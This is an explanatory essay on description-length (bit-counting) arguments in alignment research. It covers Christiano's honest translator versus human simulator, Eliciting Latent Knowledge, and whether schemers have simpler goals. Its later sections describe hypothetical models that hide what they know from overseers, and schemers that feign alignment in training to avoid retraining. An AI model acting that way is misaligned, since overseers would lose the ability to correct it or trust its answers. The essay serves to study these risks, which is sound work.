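# Bit-counting arguments about learned models and how much weight they can bear

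## What description length is and how bits become odds

A bit-counting argument is a way of predicting what a neural network will learn. The person making it lists the rival models that training might produce, assigns each an assumed description length (the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code or language), and predicts that training will favour the model with the shortest description. Such arguments appear mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because the rival models there often behave identically on every training example and start to behave differently only later.

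Suppose people train a network to answer questions, and two models would both answer every training question correctly. One reports what it represents as true, and the other predicts what a human grader would write. Someone estimates, by reflection rather than measurement, that the predicting model takes 1,000 bits and the reporting model 10,000, and concludes that training will find the predicting model. Whether that follows depends on what the bits measure and whether they affect the training process.

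### Why the training data leave a tie

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in pixels or text in numerical form, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs an answer. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs to outputs, and training is the search for a good setting. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the current setting does on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for lowering it. SGD takes a small random batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, moves every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats.

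This procedure is not guaranteed to reach a unique end point. Any number of functions can fit a finite set of examples perfectly and disagree elsewhere, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn, and failed on new images. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones. Evidently these networks can memorise labels, and memorising the true ones would have fitted the training images just as well. The training loss therefore cannot explain why SGD found a function that also worked on new images.

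Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one of several models that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple example, in which a polynomial with very many terms is fitted to points on a straight line and the loss includes a penalty that is heavier for higher powers of x. Countless wiggly curves pass through all the points, but the procedure returns the straight line because it fits them too and has the lowest penalty.

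In that example the designer wrote the bias into the loss. In a neural network the bias is mostly a by-product of the architecture, the starting weights and the way SGD updates them. For linear regression with at least as many features as data points, SGD provably finds the perfect fit whose weights are smallest overall. Deep networks are much harder to analyse. Wilson thinks they have a soft preference for models with short descriptions, which would explain why they generalise despite being able to memorise. Even if that is right, the preference can be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks with activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) tuned to each dataset. In four kinds of task, the tuned networks generalised better by learning more complex functions.

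### Measuring length

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which Grünwald prints with a one-line program of 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character. Another string records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program that prints this string has to contain all of it, so the program saves nothing. A string has a short description only if it has some regularity to exploit.

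The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, meaning a machine that can run any program. Switching to another universal machine changes this length by at most a constant, which may be large but does not depend on the output.

Learned models have description lengths too, but a figure such as "1,000 bits" can mean more than one thing. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "re-writing simplicity" from "parameter simplicity". Re-writing simplicity depends on how long the network's algorithm would be if it were translated into a language like Python. Parameter simplicity is, roughly, how few of its parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. The two measures may well correlate, but they don't have to. On the re-writing measure, at eight bits a character, 1,000 bits is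 125 characters of code and 10,000 bits is 1,250, perhaps half a page. Whether an algorithm fits in half a page depends heavily on what the language already provides.

### From bits to odds

Code lengths can be converted into probabilities because short codewords are scarce. There are only 2^k strings of k bits, so a code that gives a few things short codewords must give most things long ones. Probability is scarce in the same way because it must add up to 1. The match is exact for prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. For example, if *a* has the codeword 0, *b* has 10 and *c* has 11, their lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In general, a length of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and a probability P corresponds to a length of −log₂ P bits.

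For programs, the online encyclopedia MathWorld uses a physical picture in which a universal machine reads a stream of random bits. The chance that the stream begins with a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), the same as the chance of correctly calling L coin tosses in a row.

A simplicity prior carries the rule over to hypotheses: it is a starting probability distribution that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description length. The odds between hypotheses A and B then follow by division:

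P(A) / P(B) = 2^(−L(A)) / 2^(−L(B)) = 2^(L(B) − L(A))

A gap of k bits means prior odds of 2^k to 1. One bit gives 2 to 1, ten bits give 1,024 to 1, and twenty bits give a little over a million to 1. The 9,000-bit gap in the question-answering example gives odds that take 2,710 digits to write out. Bits that the two models have in common cancel, so we can compute the odds without knowing how many bits a whole network takes. An error of ten bits in the estimated gap puts the odds off by a factor of 1,024.

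Because bits and probabilities convert in both directions, it is easy to argue in a circle. Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" starts with a probability of about a half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. If we call the first statement "simpler" because it takes fewer bits, then "simpler" just means "more probable", and the claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable is true by definition. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes the underlying point that a thing is simple relative to some description method in exactly the way it is probable relative to some distribution.

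A bit-counting argument has content only if it measures length independently of what training favours, in Python characters or in parameters, and then gives a reason to think that training favours models that are short by that measure. The argument needs this factual claim about SGD, whereas Occam's razor is advice about which hypotheses to prefer. The claim could be true even where the advice is bad, because SGD might favour short models that go on to predict badly.

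### Adding the data

Up to this point the data have played no part. The minimum description length principle (MDL) brings them in by choosing the hypothesis H that gives the shortest total code for itself and the data D:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis, and for a hypothesis that assigns probabilities it equals −log₂ P(D|H). Data that the hypothesis makes likely take few bits to describe, and unlikely data take many. Grünwald also gives a third string, with about four times as many 0s as 1s, which is neither orderly nor fully random. Suppose exactly 2,000 of its 10,000 digits are 1s. The scores are then as follows.

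| String | Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 repeated | Fair coin | a few | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 0001 repeated | One-line program | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| One-fifth 1s | Fair coin | a few | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| One-fifth 1s | Coin that gives 1 a fifth of the time | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |
| Fair-coin tosses | Fair coin | a few | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
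| Fair-coin tosses | The string itself | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The 14 bits encode the number of 1s, which has 10,001 possible values. For the random string, a hypothesis that contains the whole string fits perfectly but doesn't shorten the total description, because the bits removed from the description of the data are added to the description of the hypothesis. The comparison is fair only if we fix the code before seeing the data. As Grünwald notes, anyone who has already seen the string can design a code that represents it as a single 1.

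The two-part score is a logarithmic form of Bayes's rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data proportional to P(D|H) × P(H). The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one with the smallest −log P(D|H) − log P(H), and replacing P(H) with a simplicity prior gives the two-part score. Vitányi and Li (2008) write in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the true prior is usually unknown, and that MDL replaces it with a fixed probability that depends on how one encodes the hypotheses. Bit-counting arguments compare models that give every training label the same probability, so L(D|H) is the same for both and the comparison depends entirely on L(H).

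For a neural network, one half of the score is much easier to define than the other. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, picture a sender who first transmits the network's parameters and then transmits the labels with the network's help. If the network is a classifier, the number of bits for the labels, L(D|H), is the usual training loss summed over the examples, apart from the choice of unit. The number of bits for the parameters, L(H), is harder to pin down because it depends on the rounding precision and the code chosen for the rounded values. Yang and colleagues point out that the precision itself shifts the balance between the two terms, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise stresses how much freedom there is in choosing such a code. If a training procedure minimised the total, the chosen code would determine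 its inductive bias. But ordinary training minimises the loss, sometimes with a penalty on large weights, and L(H) is not part of that objective, so anyone making a bit-counting argument has to show that SGD behaves as if L(H) were included.

### What the prediction requires

A difference in bits predicts the outcome of training only if five conditions all hold. A large difference leaves room for error in some of these conditions but not in others. For example, the order of the models doesn't change if the 10,000-bit model really takes 6,000 bits. But if description length has no bearing on which model SGD finds, the size of the difference is irrelevant.

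1. The hypotheses are the right ones. Both candidates can lose to a third that nobody listed, for instance a patchwork that reports the truth on some topics and predicts the grader on others. Numbers matter too, since 1,024 different models that are each ten bits longer than the shortest one have, between them, the same prior probability as the shortest.

2. The costs are right. What counts is the extra length of a component given everything else the model contains. Carlsmith observes that a network which must represent a concept anyway may need very little more to put that concept to use, and an estimate that charges for the concept twice will be far too high.

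3. The code matches the network's own bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that there is any encoding-independent fact about which individual models are simple, so a count in Python is relevant only if the network's bias resembles a preference for short Python. There is partial support for something like this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of the space of parameter settings. Narrow networks are related to short programs, but whether the bias extends to all short programs is still open. *Simple versus Short*, a technical note on Bayesian learning, gives a case where length is not the whole story. Two programs of equal length fit the data equally well, yet the Bayesian calculation favours the one that still gives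 the right output when the machine misreads a symbol of its code.

4. SGD follows that bias. A count of parameter settings describes what someone would get by drawing settings at random and keeping those that fit. SGD starts from one setting and moves by small steps, so where it ends may depend on the route. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for expecting SGD to select simple algorithms is that an algorithm using few parameters frees the rest for other work that improves performance. That is plausible while there is still loss to reduce. It does much less to break a tie between models that already fit everything.

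5. The data do not outweigh the bias. With enough typical data, Vitányi and Li note, the fit to the data swamps the prior, and this can happen sooner than a figure like 9,000 bits suggests. Suppose the trainers add questions that a typical grader would get wrong, and take care to label them correctly. If the predicting model gives each correct label a probability of 1/1,024 and the reporting model is nearly certain of it, each question costs the predicting model ten bits, and 900 of them cancel its whole advantage. Ordinary grading mistakes push the other way, because the predicting model anticipates them and the reporting model does not.

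## The arithmetic for honest answers against predicted human answers

The 1,000 and 10,000 bits in the question-answering example come from a 2021 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wanted to train models to answer questions honestly, by reporting what they represent as true, and worried that training would instead produce models that predict the labeller's answer. He later called the first kind of model a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

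In his example, a model receives a few days of video and a question about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers by looking at what did happen. Suppose the model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice in a way the labellers would not notice. If someone asks about it, a direct translator mentions the blackmail, while a human simulator gives the reassuring answer a labeller would have given.

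### Why the simulator might be shorter

Both models need a world model, a representation of how the world works. A world model good enough to predict people already includes the labellers, so the simulator only has to locate the answer that goes into the training set. The translator has to connect the world model's internal states to words. A naive translator would have to encode the meaning of natural language, and much of that information can't be compressed. Christiano wasn't sure whether a translator that takes fewer bits exists.

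He attached numbers to this to make it concrete, but he did not derive them or name the coding language they assume. The world model takes N bits, where N is one trillion. The translator head, which turns the world model's contents into an honest answer, takes another 10,000 bits, while the simulator head takes 1,000. The totals are therefore N + 10,000 and N + 1,000, so a simplicity prior favours the simulator by 9,000 bits.

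Christiano also argued that the simulator has an advantage unrelated to length, because it predicts the labellers' mistakes and so fits their labels better than the translator does. If the trainers keep collecting data and do nothing about the mistakes, training eventually selects the simulator, however strongly the inductive bias favours the translator.

### Making the translator pay for itself

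Anyone who can predict what people will say has already learned a lot about what their words mean. The simulator therefore gets language from its model of humans without extra bits. Christiano's repair specifies language first, then uses it to save bits on the model of humans.

The repaired model has a single world model and both heads. Suppose we choose its parameters at random in two stages. The first stage sets the two heads and the half of the world model that contains no facts about how humans answer questions, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage repeatedly draws the other half of the world model until the two heads agree on every training question. If the second stage accepted any draw, it would take N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, which is more than a model with either head alone needs.

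Requiring agreement saves bits because it narrows the choice. If only one in 1,024 of the possible second halves makes the heads agree, picking out a particular one of them takes ten bits fewer. To estimate the real fraction, Christiano reasoned that the heads agree only when the simulated humans use language correctly. A translator head drawn at random would use language correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), which is what a cost of 10,000 bits means. If a randomly drawn human does so equally rarely, the requirement saves 10,000 bits:

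(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That equals the number of bits needed to specify the simulator alone. One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would leave the repaired model at N + 2,000 bits. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits measure how hard it is to look up what a human says, which is unrelated to how often a random human would say something correct.

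The estimate depends on random humans being as poor a source of correct language as random heads. Christiano gave a deliberately silly case where they are not: a world model that runs physics from the Big Bang until language users evolve and take over. Almost any language user it produced would be competent, so agreement would be less surprising and would save fewer bits. The saving also can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify the translator head, because a model can always make the heads agree by copying one from the other, so at best the repair removes the simulator's advantage.

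An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle lead to the same compression. But the resulting model would have to redo the search for the second half every time it answered a question, and would be hopelessly slow. Christiano's scheme avoids this by doing the search during training.

### Adding a better labelling process

Christiano proposed labelling data with a simple process and a complex one to favour honest answers. The simple process asks a person on the scene what is happening. The complex process combines camera footage, answers from many people and help from machine-learning systems to reach the best judgement it can. The two heads must agree on a small dataset where the simple process gets everything right. The head that gives the model's answers must also fit a larger dataset, which includes cases where the simple process goes wrong and the complex process catches the error.

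A simulator of the simple process fails on those cases. The model could instead simulate the complex process, which Christiano assumed takes 2,000 bits. Each head can then be a translator, a simulator of the simple process or a simulator of the complex one, so there are nine possible pairs.

| Head that answers | Other head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
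| Translator | Complex simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Complex simulator | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex simulator | Complex simulator | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex simulator | Simple simulator | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000, by assumption | at least N + 1,000 |
| Simple simulator | Any of the three | – | – | does not fit the data |

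The honest pair in the top row needs the fewest bits, but this result depends on several guesses. The small dataset has to be rich enough to recover all 10,000 bits. The two labelling processes have to agree so routinely that their agreement saves a pair of simulators less than 1,000 bits. And the complex process has to be harder to simulate than the simple one. Christiano's best reason for expecting this was that the complex process would use machine-learning assistants as large as the model, which the model could not simply run inside itself. His biggest worry was that simulating the simple process might take similar tricks. He called the set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and thought it unlikely that many specifics of the proposal would survive.

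### Changing the numbers

Christiano did not work out how much the totals depend on the assumed figures. The calculations below show this by starting from his numbers and changing one at a time.

Suppose the second stage recovers 9,500 of the translator's 10,000 bits. The repaired model then takes N + 1,500 bits, 500 more than the plain simulator, and a simplicity prior puts the odds against it at 2^500 to 1. Even if the second stage recovers 99.9 per cent, the repaired model is still ten bits longer, and the odds against it are 1,024 to 1. So the repair needs two tiny probabilities, each estimated by reflection, to match almost exactly. The complex labels leave more room, because the shortest pair of identical simulators that fits the data takes N + 2,000 bits, and the honest pair can lose up to 1,000 bits of its saving before it becomes longer than that. But that room depends entirely on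 the guess that the complex process takes 1,000 more bits to simulate than the simple one. If it takes only 400 more, a recovery of 9,500 bits is again too small.

The world model cancels out of the comparison only if both models have the same one. Christiano described the two world models as similar, and he had in mind networks that tightly integrate the world model with the head that reads it. The translator's ten thousand bits are one part in 100 million of a trillion-bit world model. If the two world models differ in length by that fraction, the difference is as large as those ten thousand bits, and it could favour either the translator or the simulator. Nobody can estimate the length of a trillion-bit object to eight significant figures, so the argument depends on the cancellation being nearly perfect.

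The data can also overturn the result, as in the earlier example, where each corrected label was worth ten bits. If the probabilities are less extreme, with the translator giving the correct label 99 per cent and the simulator giving it 1 per cent, each corrected label is worth log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. About 1,360 such labels outweigh the 9,000-bit gap, which is very few for a model of this size. Each mistaken label that the simulator predicts with the same confidence cancels one of them.

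Christiano argues that adding some very carefully labelled cases of blackmail may not be enough, because a model can learn to predict the careful labelling process too. The 1,360 labels eliminate the simulator of the simple process, but a simulator of the complex process fits them as well as the translator does and, without the two-stage repair, is 8,000 bits shorter. The trainers can't add examples where their best process fails, because they have no better process for finding them. For the remaining errors, he suggested training on comparisons between pairs of answers, and only where the labellers are confident that one answer is worse.

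### Whether gradient descent spends bits

One reader objected to the idea of "spending" bits. If there is a finite list of possible models, spending B bits means narrowing the list to 1/2^B of its length. But SGD moves step by step from a single starting point and keeps no such list. The reader granted that the phrase makes sense for drawing models at random and discarding the failures, but training a real network that way would take too much compute. The reader also complained that Christiano's formal version added distances in parameter space to log-probabilities, as if they had the same unit.

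The reply on units was that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, acts as a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over possible weight values. Christiano's version penalises squared distance from the starting weights. Written out in bits, with θ for the weights, θ₀ for their starting values and σ for the width of the bell curve, the correspondence is:

−log₂ P(θ) = |θ − θ₀|² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant

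Moving one weight by σ adds about 0.7 bits to the penalty, and the strength of the penalty determines σ. So the units match once someone has chosen that strength.

The larger objection still stands, because the Gaussian prior penalizes how far the weights move, whereas the 10,000 bits were a guess at how much information it takes to tie language to the world model. Nothing in the exchange shows that the longer set of rules requires moving the weights farther. A squared penalty also fits badly with the two-stage sum. Moving a weight by a distance d in one stage incurs a penalty proportional to d², but moving it by d/2 in each of two stages incurs only half as much. The prior therefore favors spreading every adjustment evenly over both stages, while the argument depends on being able to put different facts in different stages. Christiano acknowledged this. A penalty on absolute distance would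 suit his reasoning better, because the total is the same however the movement is divided.

### Attacking the repair without numbers

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Christiano on these ideas, dropped the numbers and kept the algebra in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). In this version both models derive facts from a world model W, deduce consequences, and pass the results to a final function. The function f⁺ puts the facts into words, and f⁻ looks up what a human would say. Everything before the final function is common to both models, so a simplicity prior gives the honest model at least an even chance only if

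L(f⁺ | W) ≤ L(f⁻ | W)

where L(f | W) is the number of bits needed to specify f to someone who already has W. Without W, f⁺ is surely much longer. But W contains people who speak the language, and f⁺ may be able to reuse what W already encodes about them. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this closes the whole gap. In that case the figure of 10,000 bits charges for the same knowledge twice, and the translator needs no repair.

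The reuse could also plausibly fail. If W represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to read the meanings of words off it. If W instead contains a model of human reasoning, that model includes human mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse it copies them too, which makes f⁺ another simulator. Hubinger assumed for the rest of the analysis that the problem is real, and then played both sides of a game. A defender proposes a prior and an honest model that should do well under it. An attacker looks for a dishonest model that does better, or for a reason why the savings the defender expects don't occur.

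The simplest objection, bit-splitting, is that Christiano's sum counts no bits for dividing the parameters into two blocks. Choosing the division that leaves exactly the facts about humans for the second block, out of all possible divisions, may itself require bits. Any such bits would add to a total that only just ties without them. Hubinger saw a possible solution in architectures that let each block grow as large as it needs to, with a penalty proportional to its size.

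The composition attack relies on a model being able to impose any condition on the second block, as long as the bits needed to state the condition are counted. A rival simulator could move the entire world model into the second block and require only that its facts be consistent with one another. This saves many bits because few random world models are consistent. The honest model can require consistency too, in addition to agreement between its heads. But if consistency already determines part of how the simulated people talk, requiring agreement saves fewer bits, and the saving is smaller than the number of bits needed to specify the translator. An overlap of 500 bits between the savings from consistency and agreement would produce exactly the 500-bit loss calculated above.

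The problem gets worse if the rival's condition is stricter and requires the world model to predict one part of every training input from the rest. This might determine most of the world model, including language. Hubinger thought this probably defeated the original proposal, and tried checking agreement over all possible inputs to remove information about the training set from the condition. But even a sensible human answers wrongly on strange inputs, so the modified check has to exclude questions that the simulated human could not understand.

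That exemption allows the "rocks for brains" attack, in which a simulated human who understands nothing is excused from every question and so passes the check automatically. Such a human would not fit the training data, but the attack still works because the saving depends on how rarely a randomly drawn human passes. If this human takes r bits to specify, a random draw passes with probability at least 2^(−r), so the check can save at most r bits. A human with rocks for brains has a very short description, so the check saves almost nothing to offset the bits spent on the translator. Hubinger hoped to find a simple definition of basic facts that could replace the test of understanding, and left this for future work.

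None of these arguments required measuring how many bits a model takes. The rocks-for-brains attack works whether the translator takes 10,000 bits or ten million, because it shows that the offsetting savings are small either way. Algebra of this kind is good at exposing hidden conditions in a proposal, such as that splitting adds no bits or that savings don't overlap. It also relies on approximations, such as the assumption that the shortest model satisfying a condition accounts for nearly all the probability, which Hubinger called "somewhat sketchy". Its main limit is that every step assumes a simplicity prior. It can show that a repair fails under such a prior, but showing that trained networks have one requires experiments in which honest and imitative answers fit the same data.

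### A simulator with its own model of people

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the same problem in a vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible course of action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The designers therefore add a reporter, a head that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to translate the system's internal model of the vault into answers, rather than simulate a person watching the video.

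In Christiano's earlier argument, the simulator needed little added complexity because it reused the world model's representation of humans. In the vault example, it carries its own description of how humans reason. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" prefers this version because a designer who prevented the reuse would still have to deal with a reporter that models humans by itself. The change seems at first to favor honesty, since the simulator now has to specify human concepts and all the relations between them, while the translator only has to specify what each concept corresponds to inside the predictor. A penalty on complexity might then select the translator.

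The problem is that the simulator's length depends on the human model and stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator's length also depends on the predictor and has no obvious upper limit. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while humans see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. To say where an object is, the translator must store the object's pattern of cells, which takes space proportional to the number of cells. The simulator stores only rules such as "moves diagonally", which grow more slowly, so the translator is longer when the objects are large enough. This assumes that the patterns have no short description of their own, since a large pattern that a small program can generate would add little to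 the translator's length.

Christiano and colleagues make this argument within a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other wins by describing a single plausible case where it fails. The second side can win by showing that the simulator may be shorter. They do not present the argument as a forecast of actual training, which would require the simulator to be shorter in actual networks. They concede that their most vivid example, a predictor that reasons in terms of fundamental physics, isn't particularly realistic. When they write the complexity penalty as pseudocode, they use the squared size of the reporter's weights, which they describe as probably not the most realistic choice.

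They also revive the idea of a translator that offsets its own length. A precise dictionary between human concepts and the predictor's variables contains a lot of information about the predictor, so the same parameters could both define the reporter and help specify the predictor. The saving cannot exceed the predictor's length, so it can be large for a trillion-bit predictor but must be small for one that consists of a few physical laws applied repeatedly. Their counterexample is a predictor of the second kind, which has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to run.

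In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, offered money for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, with awards totalling $274,000. Many of its counterexamples suppose that the simulator is so much simpler and faster than the translator that it can add a disguise and keep its advantage. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the world changes behind an unchanged video, but a simulator can imitate this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random choices. Others proposed detecting machinery that predicts humans, but a simulator can scramble that machinery. On Christiano's illustrative figures, such tricks could add up to 9,000 bits and still leave the simulator shorter. If the real gap is small, or the translator is the shorter of the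 two, these counterexamples are no longer convincing.

One prize-winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. Early on, translation might be the shortest option, and updating a translator slightly might always take fewer bits than switching to simulation. The Alignment Research Center answered that a predictor can acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. Even if the new representation has little influence at first, the translator must be able to translate all of it at once, and simulating a human may add fewer bits.

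### An impossibility theorem without description lengths

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion without counting bits. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which facts affect which others, what an AI system observes when it decides, and what its reward depends on. In one example, a system learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. The engineer is always right during training, but later the system is given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to see.

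Reporting the truth and reporting the engineer's verdict both earn the highest possible reward in training. The theorem implies that a training strategy *may* produce the system that simulates the engineer if the strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training. A companion theorem gives the stronger result that every sufficiently capable system is a simulator when the engineer makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict. This is the exact counterpart of Christiano's point that a better fit eventually outweighs any prior.

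The theorem for error-free training attaches no probability to the bad outcome, and it relies mostly on the condition of indifference. A procedure with an inductive bias is not indifferent, and the dispute is over whether SGD has a bias that separates translators from simulators. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that was supposed to make honest answers require extra bits. Their result therefore holds even if honest answers require no extra bits, and it does not show which of the two models a biased procedure would favour.

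## Whether schemers have simpler goals

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to a different long-term goal. It might want to collect gold coins for as long as the world lasts, and do what its designers ask in the meantime so that they deploy it instead of retraining it. A model that wants what its designers want can give the same answers throughout training, so the two can have the same training loss, as the direct translator and the human simulator did. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argued that a bias towards short descriptions favours the schemer.

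### Three models that do equally well

Hubinger supposes that the training tasks are so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the designers want. Three kinds of model could do well. An internally aligned model has the designers' objective written into it as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal and works out that the best way to pursue it, for now, is to do what the designers want.

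To compare their lengths, Hubinger splits each model into three parts:

L(model) = L(world model) + L(optimisation procedure) + L(goal)

The optimisation procedure is the part of a model that finds ways of reaching a goal. All three models have to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be the same for each. These terms then cancel, as the trillion bits did in Christiano's sum, and the model whose goal has the shortest description has the shortest description overall.

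The internally aligned model needs enough bits to state the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a rule for finding the objective in the world, but that rule has to work in every case that training covers. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The duckling's rule is short, but it fails for a duckling raised by people, and fixing it requires more facts about mothers. The schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. If the designers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two goals get longer but the schemer's does not, which is the same advantage the simulator had in the vault example. At some point the schemer's goal must be the shortest of the three.

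This argument depends on the objective being complicated. Carlsmith says it might be as simple as getting gold coins within one training episode. He also quotes Hubinger's later view, from joint work, that minimising next-word prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger had already guessed, without much confidence, that training on text prediction alone would not produce schemers, mainly because that objective is so simple.

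### The cost in speed

A schemer has to do some reasoning that the other models can skip. A schemer whose goal is gold coins, for example, must work out that it will get more of them in the end if it does what training rewards now. This takes computation, so a bias towards fast algorithms would make schemers less likely.

Hubinger thinks this offers some hope, but not much. Developers build bigger models because they want more computation, and he expects a strong bias towards speed to make models worse. His evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data. That gives developers a reason not to impose a strong speed bias, but ordinary training could still have a weak one. As one commenter on the talk observed, computation is always limited, so among models that generalise well, the faster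 ones can do more with it. The experiment also doesn't separate speed from description length. A network with fewer parameters does less computation and takes fewer bits to write down, so the same result could count against a preference for short descriptions.

### Ten bits or ten thousand

Hubinger said that alignment researchers are "some number of bits underwater" and that the number matters a great deal, but he did not estimate the schemer's advantage. Ten bits might be recoverable with something like ensembling (training several models and combining them), while ten thousand might require a fundamentally different way of training.

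He seems to mean bits that convert into odds, as they do under a simplicity prior. When someone asked how much doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception would help, he answered that this was only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were so small. He guessed that training against deception in a model's written reasoning would also gain about two bits, because the next-simplest schemer, which keeps its deception out of the text, is hardly more complicated.

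In the same exchange, Hubinger estimated off the top of his head that reinforcement learning in complex environments has about a 90 per cent chance of eventually producing schemers if developers keep scaling it up. That is odds of 9 to 1, or a little over three bits. Someone can consistently give those odds and believe that the gap is large, because the argument for the gap may be wrong. But then nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the argument applies to real training, and the exact number of bits hardly matters.

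### Representing a goal and pointing to it

Carlsmith tried to put an upper limit on the advantage a schemer could get from having a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts about as complex as honesty. If it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters compared with a model whose goal was honesty, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith thinks this estimate overstates the schemer's advantage.

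It is generous mainly because a schemer whose trainers reward honest answers has to know what honesty is to give them. The relevant quantity is therefore L(goal | world model), the number of extra bits needed to make something a goal once the world model represents it. Hubinger's 2021 comparison of f⁺ and f⁻ used the same kind of conditional length.

Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* is probably harder to represent. But if a network has learned both concepts, and its goal is an instruction such as "go for that" which points to a concept stored elsewhere, it isn't obvious why pointing to *wabi-sabi* should take more parameters than pointing to pleasure.

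A schemer's goal might take fewer bits to specify if the network kept its concepts in something like a numbered list. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the designers' goal is number 12,634, and some goals suitable for a schemer are among the first hundred. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and no number up to 100 has more than seven, so the schemer's goal takes at least seven fewer bits, which corresponds to odds of 128 to 1. Carlsmith considers this the best way to argue from simplicity to scheming, at least if one looks only at the finished models. Some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, and more of them would suit a schemer.

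He then puts an upper limit on this advantage too. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that doesn't lead to scheming has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

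### Fifty parameters or fifty bits

Under a strict simplicity prior, however, a 50-bit difference gives odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favor of the simpler model. The share of the network that those bits make up doesn't affect the odds, because the bits that both models need cancel. The earlier limit of a million parameters, at one bit each, would give odds with 301,030 digits. So a difference that looks negligible to Carlsmith would be decisive for anyone who accepts such a prior.

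Schemers can be more probable as a group even if their pointers are no shorter. If every pointer took 50 bits, no single schemer would be more probable than the one model with the designers' goal. But most of the 2^50 concepts might serve as long-term goals, in which case schemers together would be about 10^15 times as probable as that model. Hubinger uses the number of possible goals and the length of the shortest one as two ways to approximate the schemers' total probability.

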